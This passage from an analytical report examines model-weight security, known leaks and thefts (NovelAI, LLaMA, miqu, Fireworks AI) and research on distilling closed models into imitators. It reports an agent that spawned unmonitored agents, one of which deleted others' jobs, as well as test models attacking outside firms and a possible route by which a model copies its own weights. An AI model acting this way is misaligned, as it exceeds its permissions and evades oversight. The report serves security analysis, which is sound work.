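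OpenAI publishes less, and most recent information about it concerns its staff and offices. According to another Financial Times report, cited in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. In a filing before its stock market listing, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that hostile states might pressure employees after they joined.

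The recruitment suggests that both companies take the threat of spies seriously, though it does not raise a company's rating much by itself. A former intelligence officer may spot a suspicious applicant, but engineers still have to build the isolated storage and hardware limits that SL4 also requires.

Even less information is public about other developers. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and Constantin reports that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. No rating of Google, xAI or the Chinese developers on RAND's scale appears to be public. The lack of a public rating is not evidence of weak security, nor is Anthropic's unusual openness evidence that it is worse protected than its competitors.

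Theft hardly matters to Chinese companies once they have published a model's weights, but they still have to protect unreleased models. In most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes a foreign government working in secret. A developer will find it much harder to keep weights from its own government if its country's intelligence services operate domestically.

### The dispute over cost

Many defences against theft also hinder researchers, who want to run, alter and inspect a model, ideally without asking permission each time. Some experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless a company sharply cut the number of people with access, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered so large a cut unnecessary or impossible. The most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that threatened productivity and collaboration.

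Rosen's recommendations would have similar drawbacks. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen wants developers to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can reach. These steps could slow the development of new models, but neither side in the dispute has offered a convincing estimate of how much.

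The best available evidence on how much security work slows a company is Anthropic's effort in spring 2026. Anthropic says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer, and the company still released Fable 5 on 9 June. This suggests that serious security work doesn't bring a company to a halt, but it is little evidence of how much SL4 would slow one down. Anthropic was catching up on several problems at once, while SL4 would restrict researchers' work every day.

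Good engineering can reduce that daily burden. Most research does not require reading the complete weights, and RAND recommends interfaces that let people run or study a model without being able to copy it. If these work well, a company may not need to choose between giving a dozen people access to the weights and giving it to several hundred. Building them takes time, though, and RAND expected some of the work at the highest security level to take years.

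A company that slows its research to improve security may fall behind rivals that do not, even if every company would prefer that all of them were secure. Anthropic's policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. The industry recommendations refer to SL4, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A sceptic might find it convenient for a company to recommend a level it has not reached, but a company would also do this if it believed the security was necessary and could not afford to be the only one paying for it. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do "a lot more" and that the government should require it.

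People also disagree about whether companies can reach the top levels without a government's help. RAND thought SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Mehta reports that Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and specialist knowledge with AI companies. The case for this is fairly strong, because companies cannot easily prepare for attack methods that only intelligence agencies know about. Hiring former officials helps, but their knowledge goes out of date.

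The need for government help is a weak reason for companies to wait. A company can limit outgoing data, reduce access and isolate its storage without that help, and those measures are a large part of SL4. Government help also doesn't guarantee security, since RAND's examples of severe breaches include several at US intelligence agencies.

The required level of security may also rise as other defences improve. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August risk report predicts that better identity checks and protection against distillation will make theft more attractive, because other ways of using a model without safeguards will become more expensive. This complicates the earlier calculation, in which eliminating imitators was worth far more than perfect security. A developer that stopped imitators would have more to lose from theft and might face more attempts.

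### Undetected theft

A security level describes how hard it would be to steal the weights, so it cannot show whether somebody has already stolen them. A company with poor security may have avoided theft so far through luck. A company that reaches SL4 next year may already have lost a model that it kept at SL2, and improving its defences will not affect the thief's copy.

The absence of a known theft is only weak reassurance. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Sometimes the victim may not know either. In a case in Anthropic's August report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which Anthropic's monitoring did not cover, and one of them deleted a large number of other people's jobs.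 According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out because of the deletions. Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake. But a theft through the same gap might have left no such clue, because copying a file deletes nothing.

If a developer has noticed no theft of its model, how much that lowers the chance of a theft depends on how likely the developer was to notice one. Suppose there was a 10% chance that somebody had stolen the model. If the developer would have noticed a theft by now 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 7%. If it would have noticed 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

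Better monitoring makes the absence of detected thefts stronger evidence that none occurred, even when it does nothing to keep intruders out. One method is to place fake model weights on a company's systems and watch for anyone who touches them. Anthropic announced plans to do this in October 2024, and RAND asks for similar traps at SL3. The fakes might well catch an outsider exploring an unfamiliar network, but an employee who knows where the real weights are has no reason to touch them.

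## Leaks and thefts on record

Four cases make up most of the public record of leaked or stolen weights. In three, anyone could download the files, and no developer managed to recall them. None of the four involved the best closed model of its time, and in three of the four, the weights were already on machines that didn't belong to the developer when they were leaked or stolen.

| Model | Date | How the weights got out | Who had them besides the developer | Who could get them afterwards |
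|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator | October 2022 | Intrusion into the company's online storage | Nobody with permission to use them | Anyone |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Somebody posted them | Approved researchers | Anyone |
| Mistral's "miqu" | January 2024 | A customer's employee posted them | Early customers | Anyone |
| Models of Fireworks AI's customers | October 2026 | Intrusion into the company that hosted them | Fireworks | The intruders, as far as anyone has said |

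### NovelAI's image generator

NovelAI sells subscriptions to a service that writes stories and draws pictures. On 3 October 2022 it launched an image generator for anime-style art, made by fine-tuning the open-weight model Stable Diffusion. Subscribers could use the generator only through NovelAI's website. Three days later somebody broke into the company's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and into some of its other storage. The intruder took source code and weights, which soon circulated on the message board 4chan and through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system.

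The model spread quickly partly because it was small. Image models of that generation took up a few gigabytes, so people could download one in minutes on a home internet connection and run it on a gaming computer. People also already had the software. NovelAI had built on Stable Diffusion, and within days the most popular free program for running Stable Diffusion could also load the leaked files.

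NovelAI could change its passwords and ask websites to take the files down, but it could not remove copies from people's own computers. Hobbyists then made the leak harder to trace by merging the model with others. If two models have the same structure, anyone can average their weights to get a third model with some of the traits of both. The merged file no longer matches the stolen one, so a website cannot find it by looking for exact copies. Many of the anime models that hobbyists shared over the following year were widely believed to derive from NovelAI's.

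This is the only one of the three public leaks that involved a model its developer had kept to itself. The company survived the leak, continued to sell subscriptions and trained better models.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in one set of tests. Meta gave the weights, case by case, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. Meta said the licence was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

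LLaMA was therefore never a closed model in the sense used here. Approved researchers ran it on their own machines, and Meta could not have switched those copies off even if nobody had leaked them. Meta relied on every recipient to keep a promise. The models also had no refusal training, because Meta released them before the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a 4chan user posted a BitTorrent link to all four models. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server for a company to shut down. The models have about 117 billion parameters in total, each stored in two bytes, so they take up roughly 235 gigabytes. Downloading them all takes a little over five hours on a 100-megabit connection, and the smallest takes about 18 minutes.

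Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. On 6 March it sent Hugging Face a legal notice asking it to remove copies of the model, and Hugging Face did so. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub on 20 March, concerned a project containing a script that downloaded the weights from another site. Because other users had copied the project, GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. This removed several hundred ways of finding the weights but did not remove the weights, which were hosted elsewhere.

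On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program for running the LLaMA models on ordinary computers. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that somebody got the largest version working on a single data-centre chip and that Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford trained the 7-billion-parameter version on the outputs of an OpenAI model to make Alpaca.

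The Stanford group held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed releasing them with Meta, but an anonymous 4chan user had no reason to do the same. Legal notices work best on identifiable people with jobs and reputations to lose, who are also the people least likely to use a model for fraud. A company that wanted to build a product on LLaMA would still have had to worry about a lawsuit from Meta, so the notices probably protected Meta's commercial interests better than they protected the public.

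In June 2023 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risk. Hawley's office said in a statement that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared "to have been minimal". Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak. But a leak takes only one careless or disloyal recipient, and the chance of having one rises with the number of people approved. If each recipient independently had a hypothetical 0.1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients would be 63%.

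The senators worried about spam, fraud and malware. It is hard to tell how much of this LLaMA caused, because people could already download other language models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B. In one of the best-known offensive uses, an engineer named Alfredo Ortega used the 13-billion-parameter model to run a chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately, which would mean the chatbot did not depend on the leak.

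Meta never got the weights back. Fortune (2023) reported during the leak that the company would continue its open research. On 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a better family of models that anyone could download and use for many commercial purposes. The leak had given the public LLaMA about four and a half months before Meta gave away its successor. The harm would have been greater if Meta had been charging for access to LLaMA, or if LLaMA had had a dangerous ability that no open model could match.

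### Mistral's "miqu"

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted "miqu", a 70-billion-parameter language model with no stated maker, on Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its API. A few days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on social media that miqu was an old Mistral model, made by training Meta's Llama 2 further, and that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked it.

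The customer had the files because Mistral had given the weights to a few selected companies so it could start working with them quickly. Many businesses ask for this arrangement because it lets them use a model without sending their data to anyone else. But it also makes the model's security depend on the staff of every customer that has the weights.

Somebody had quantised the leaked copy, rounding each weight so that it took up less space. The largest of the posted files was about 50 gigabytes, whereas the model would fill 140 at two bytes per parameter. Rounding loses some quality, but miqu still did very well in users' tests. Within days hobbyists had converted the files back into a format suitable for further training. Conversion could not restore the lost precision, but it let them fine-tune the model and merge it with others, much as people had done with NovelAI's.

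Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark in the files or in the model's behaviour. A watermark can help a developer prove that a model is its own and may show which customer's copy leaked. This gives customers a reason to be careful, but it does not stop a leaked copy from running. Mistral did not try to have the files removed, but Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page, suggesting that the anonymous user consider crediting Mistral.

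His relaxed response made commercial sense. The model was old, and Mistral released a stronger one the following month. A takedown would have drawn more attention to the files without deleting the copies people had already downloaded. A developer whose leaked model was dangerous could hardly have joked about it, but would have had no better remedy.

### The Fireworks AI breach

Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies. It has more than 10,000 customers, some of whom train their own models on its machines. Cursor, which makes coding software, tells its users that Fireworks hosts Cursor's custom models. A company that uses a host this way may keep its weights from the public, but it has to trust the host with them.

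On 6 October 2026 Fireworks discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. In its first public notice, three days later, the company said that the intruder had reached secrets, such as passwords and API keys, that some customers had stored for their testing jobs. Fireworks had no evidence at that point that anyone had touched customers' models or datasets, according to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026).

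Fireworks revised that assessment a month later, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks. On 9 November it announced that the October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). In a second intrusion, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October they used the provider to reach Fireworks and run their own program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files.

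"Incomplete" could mean that some of the files are missing, in which case the intruder may have nothing that works, because a language model passes every request through all of its layers in turn. It could also mean that the files are a snapshot from the middle of training, which may work nearly as well as the finished model. Two Chinese-language reports translate the word differently. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the weights as unfinished, while *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes them as not whole. Fireworks' customers need to know which is right, because it affects whether the intruder has a usable model.

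Fireworks attributed the activity to a criminal group seeking money. Such groups steal companies' access to AI models and resell it, a practice called LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google's security researchers, who found victims facing more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. A thief seeking that kind of profit has little use for a customer's half-trained model, which may explain why nobody is known to have published or sold the weights.

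Using somebody else's account is easier than stealing a large model and finding the hardware to run it, so most criminals may have little interest in weights as long as stolen accounts remain cheap and plentiful. Account theft also leaves the developer in control, because cancelling a stolen key ends the access.

Fireworks cancelled and replaced credentials, isolated the affected systems, and moved some training work to a better-protected environment. 杨 reports that it also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading certain datasets themselves. These steps make another theft less likely. Notion, a Fireworks customer whose users' chat transcripts were among the exposed data, cut its connection to Fireworks on 3 November and the next day deleted everything it had stored there. That was 11 days after the second intrusion, and the deletion could not affect any copies the attackers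 had made.

By mid-November, Fireworks had not said how the attackers first got its credentials. It still expected to learn more, so the known extent of the breach may grow again.

### Incidents in which no weights are known to have left

Several better-known incidents at leading AI companies involved something other than model weights. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details about the design of its technology. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer information and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

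In a more serious case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI infrastructure to a personal account between May 2022 and spring 2023. The files described Google's specialised chips, the software that makes thousands of them work together, and the networking equipment that connects them. During the same period he was secretly involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

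Under US law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The verdict established that an insider at a leading AI company had taken valuable AI technology for a foreign state's benefit, but not that anybody had stolen a model. Chip designs and cluster software might help competitors catch up sooner, much like the algorithmic insights that RAND studied.

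Google did not start questioning Ding until December 2023, about 19 months after he first transferred files. He had legitimate access to them, as many engineers did, and copied the material in a way that avoided immediate detection. A company that can miss someone taking a thousand documents this way might also miss someone taking a small model, though a very large one would be harder to hide.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had used Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of a model that Anthropic was offering only to selected organisations. They had got in through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity had reached its own systems. These users did not have the weights, so Anthropic could cut them off once it knew about them.

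A model might also copy its own weights to an outside machine. In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside companies. In the attack on Hugging Face described earlier, OpenAI's models, which it was testing with weakened refusals, reached internal datasets and credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A model can carry out such attacks over a network while its weights stay on the developer's servers, and no weights are known to have left OpenAI or Anthropic.

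### What the silence about state theft is worth

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a government had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the known cases came to light in ways that would not have exposed theft by a government.

The leaks of NovelAI's model, LLaMA and miqu became known because somebody posted the files. An intelligence service has strong reasons to keep stolen weights secret. If the victim learned of the theft, it would look for the security hole, close it, and perhaps replace the model sooner. The thief would then lose access to later models, which are probably worth more than the one it has. Publishing the weights would also give them to rival governments.

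People can sometimes identify a stolen model if whoever holds it offers it to the public. They recognised miqu's origin from its answers within days, and a developer could compare a competitor's suspicious model with its own in much more detail. But if a government ran a stolen model only in its own data centres, for its analysts or hackers, there would be no public answers to compare. Evidence would have to come from a defector, a criminal case or another country's spies, and officials might well keep it secret to protect their source.

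Companies also have limited reasons to announce a theft of weights. The laws that force them to disclose breaches mostly protect personal information. Uber, for example, filed public notices after the Fireworks breach because the attackers had used Fireworks' credentials to reach drivers' licence data. Weights contain no list of customers to notify. OpenAI kept quiet about the breach of its forum for some 15 months, until a newspaper found out.

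Early statements are weak evidence too, even from an honest company, because the investigation is often unfinished. Fireworks said in October that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, but its answer changed after a month of investigation. On 2 November it told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion investigated and found that the set included artificial test examples but no customer data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that customers' data might be involved after all.

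The earlier calculation used an annual rate of theft or leakage, h, with illustrative values of 0.05 and 0.2. The public record offers a little evidence about which is more plausible. Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each had models worth stealing for four years, or 12 company-years, and that a share d of thefts becomes public. The chance that no theft becomes public is then e^(−12hd).

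| Share of thefts that become public (d) | Chance of a clean record if h = 0.05 | Chance of a clean record if h = 0.2 | How strongly the record favours the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 55% | 9% | 6 to 1 |
| Half | 74% | 30% | 2.5 to 1 |
| One in ten | 94% | 79% | 1.2 to 1 |

Four years without a reported theft would be fairly strong evidence for the lower rate if every theft became public, but almost no evidence if only one in ten did. The secrecy that RAND's experts described suggests that the last row is closer to the truth for governments. The first row may be closer for people who want to post the files online, so we can be more confident that nobody has leaked a leading closed model to the public than that no government has one.

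American officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling closed American models. A company that already had the weights of such a model would have much less need to collect its answers through an API, which suggests that those developers do not have the weights. This is weaker evidence that their government lacks them, because its intelligence agencies might keep a stolen model for themselves.

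## Experiments on training imitators from a model's outputs

The value of a recall depends partly on r, the share of a dangerous skill that imitators already have. Many experiments on harmless skills have measured how much a student model gains from training on a teacher model's outputs. In some, the student came close to the teacher, and in others it ended up worse than before. Students do best when the skill is narrow and the base model they start from is already strong. Broad knowledge and long computer tasks have proved much harder to pass on.

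### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, worked with classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. A classifier gives each label a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of label i = e^(z_i/T) / (sum of e^(z_j/T) over all labels j)

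Here z_i is the score of label i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Suppose a teacher classifies a photograph of a BMW and gives "car" a score of 4, "garbage truck" 2 and "carrot" 0.

| Temperature | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

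A human would label a photograph of a car only as "car". The teacher's probabilities contain more information, because they also show that the car looks more like a truck than like a carrot. At a temperature of 1, the small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both models while the student learns to match the teacher. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

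Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the student is. The loss for distillation is a weighted average of two parts:

loss = (1 − w) × H + w × T² × D

H is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the student gives to the correct label at T = 1. D is the divergence between the teacher's probabilities q_i and the student's s_i at temperature T, the sum of q_i × ln(q_i/s_i) over all labels. Hinton and colleagues use a cross-entropy in place of D, which differs from D only by an amount that the student cannot change. They multiply this term by T² because a higher temperature reduces its effect on the student's parameters by roughly that factor. They generally got the best results when they gave H a much smaller weight than the other term.

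The table applies this loss to three possible students, with T = 2 and w = 0.9.

| Student's scores (car, truck, carrot) | H | T² × D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.01 |

The student with scores of 4, 0 and 0 gives the right answer a higher probability than the teacher does, and it would have the lowest loss if measured against human labels alone. But it gives trucks and carrots equal probability, so its loss measured against the teacher's outputs is far higher than that of the student that matches the teacher.

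Hinton and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. A small student network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after also learning to match a larger teacher network, which made 67. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

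### Learning from text alone

In a language model, the labels are tokens, and the model picks one at every position in the text. A developer distilling its own model can compare the teacher's and the student's probabilities for every possible token at each position. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that it requires the teacher's full probabilities and a tokenizer (the scheme for cutting text into tokens) that both models share, and that the strongest closed models usually offer neither.

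An outsider learns only which token the teacher picked from its text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, in the loss, the teacher's probabilities become 1 for the chosen token and 0 for every other, so D becomes −ln of the student's probability for the chosen token. Developers use the same loss to fine-tune a model on examples written by people, so making an imitator takes no special technique. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on saved answers as the standard approach to distilling closed models.

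An outsider could in principle recover the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but a long answer can branch at every token. If the teacher's most likely token has an 87% chance at each position, only about 6% of answers will follow the most likely path for 20 tokens. The outsider therefore rarely sees the same context twice, and the student has to generalise from single samples.

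Lacking the teacher's probabilities may hurt a student model less than one would expect. *TAD* (2026) trained a model that controls a simulated robot arm, using only recordings of a better model's actions. The student's success rate on a task of placing objects rose from 26.2% to 76.6%. A student with access to the teacher's probabilities reached 81.6%, and the teacher reached 93.8%. The two students had different training budgets, so the five-point gap is only a rough measure of how much the probabilities helped.

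An outsider can also have the teacher score several of the student's answers to a question, then use reinforcement learning to make the better ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model R1, describes one way to train on such scores. The method subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training makes the first answer less likely and the last more likely, while the other two have no effect. DeepSeek mostly took its scores from fixed rules, such as checking whether the final answer to a maths problem was right, but the method also works with a teacher's scores.

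Grades suit skills that the student already has to some degree. If all its attempts are equally bad, they get the same score and it learns nothing from them. Written comments can help more. In *EvoOPD* (2026), a closed teacher reads the student's attempts and explains what went wrong, and the method gradually changes the kind of feedback it requests, because some kinds teach better than others. The comments correct mistakes that the student actually makes, but somebody has to pay for new requests to the teacher throughout training, whereas saved answers can be reused indefinitely.

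### The first imitators of ChatGPT

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started the first wave of cheap imitators. The researchers took 175 tasks written by people and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write similar ones and answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers blind, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

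That test was small, and its judges mostly had to rely on how good an answer looked. Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city stopped being the capital in 1974.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested imitation much more thoroughly. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the imitators' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

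The imitators scored almost no better than the original LLaMA on standard tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, but they had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the best-trained imitator 81%, nearly as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The imitators also sounded more authoritative, which probably made raters who did not know the subject less likely to notice wrong answers. They copied some of ChatGPT's caution too, and wrote less toxic text than the original LLaMA.

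Gudibande and colleagues also trained imitators on a much narrower set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT. They modelled these on Natural Questions, a test of the sort of facts found in Wikipedia.

| Model | Before imitation | After broad conversations | After narrow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

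Training on broad conversations made both students worse at the test, while training on a far smaller set of relevant questions closed about two-thirds of the larger student's gap to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied dataset or a better base model. They expected open developers to gain more from improving base models than from collecting more imitation data.

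### Reasoning traces

Both base models and training data had changed by early 2025. Developers had begun training models to write long reasoning traces, in which a model tries an approach, checks it and starts again if it fails. These traces were much better than chat responses for training imitators.

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples generated with its R1 model. DeepSeek owned R1, so this was not unauthorized copying, but the smaller models learned only from text, as an imitator's model would. The 32-billion-parameter model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for secondary-school students, compared with 79.8% for R1.

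To see what the teacher contributed, DeepSeek also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0% and did worse than the distilled student on every other test DeepSeek reported. A small developer could hardly have afforded that much reinforcement learning, but could have fine-tuned on R1's traces.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a large part of this gain from 1,000 examples. They gathered 59,029 difficult questions and used the API of a Google Gemini model to get a reasoning trace and an answer for each. Then they removed faulty examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They picked 1,000 of the remaining examples across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

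The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for the Gemini model. The test has only 30 problems, so the student went from eight correct answers to 15. It got two more right when the researchers made it continue by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, too small an improvement over the chosen 1,000 to distinguish from chance. The researchers' automatic grader found that only about 54% of the chosen traces reached the right answer. Showing the student how to work on a hard problem evidently mattered more than showing it correct solutions.

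*The Distillation Game* (2026) and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) each compare students trained on full traces with students trained only on final answers. *The Distillation Game* used traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, and MATH of harder competition problems.

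| Experiment | Student | Test | Answers only | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Distillation Game* | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 3.4% | 51.8% to 54.8% |
| *The Distillation Game* | Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 11.3% | 12.1% to 16.3% |
| *Protecting Language Models* | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 5.2% | 57.7% |
| *Protecting Language Models* | Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 6.8% | 15.4% |
| *Protecting Language Models* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 6.1% | 74.9% |
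| *Protecting Language Models* | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 10.4% | 44.2% |

The very large difference on GSM8K overstates what the closed teachers contributed. A student trained on bare answers learns to give a number without working through the problem, which would hurt its performance whoever wrote the answers. Some of the gain from traces comes from learning to work step by step, which a student could also learn from an open-weight teacher. In *The Distillation Game*, summaries of traces, which reveal less of the reasoning, gave results between those of bare answers and full traces.

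### The strength of the base model

The MATH results also depended heavily on the student. The Qwen model has half as many parameters as the Llama model but scored almost three times as high after training on full traces. The students in the failed experiments of 2023 and the successful ones of 2025 differed in a similar way. LLaMA 13B contained much less knowledge than ChatGPT, and training on chat transcripts could not make up for that. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved 84% of a set of MATH problems before Muennighoff and colleagues trained it.

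Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that their student could already reason in some sense, because its original training data contained much reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. DeepSeek's experiments offer some support. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning, without a teacher, to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from August 2024. That model predates the first of the new reasoning models, so it could not have seen their traces. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after this training, compared with 7.9% for a sibling model that had learned to follow instructions but had not gone through the reinforcement learning.

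But activation cannot be the whole explanation. If the traces only switched on something already present, long reinforcement learning should have done so too, yet DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model plateaued 26 points below the distilled one. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) offers a reason. Distilled models tried several approaches to a problem and commented on their own progress more often than models trained only by reinforcement learning. So a base model may have the knowledge needed for a problem but seldom find a good way to use it, and a teacher's traces show it how.

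On this account, methods should transfer better than facts, because one method works for many problems while the student has to learn each fact separately. R1's 32-billion-parameter student fits this pattern. On AIME, it closed about 86% of the gap between R1 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a close relative of the model the student started from. It closed only about 58% of the gap on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require more specialised knowledge. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved three times as many AIME problems as OpenAI's GPT-4o but did much worse on the science questions.

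An imitator's maker therefore has to decide which skills to collect examples of, though the imitator can also pick up skills slightly beyond those in the examples. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a closed model's harmless-looking answers can also improve an imitator's dangerous skills.

### Agents

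By 2026 much of the research had moved from models that answer questions to agents, which carry out tasks by giving commands to a computer and reading the results. Each training example is then a trajectory, a full record of the commands and results.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, tested whether the best agent is also the best teacher. They turned questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow into tasks that a computer could check, and collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four models on the same tasks. Then they trained two Qwen3 students on each set and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of difficult command-line tasks.

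| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | Qwen3-8B after training | Qwen3-32B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest agent, but the students trained on its outputs were the weakest. It finished its tasks in few steps, often changing a file without looking at it first. DeepSeek-V3.2 repeatedly listed folders, opened files and checked its results. Yang and colleagues think students learn more from DeepSeek-V3.2's approach because it shows what each action was based on.

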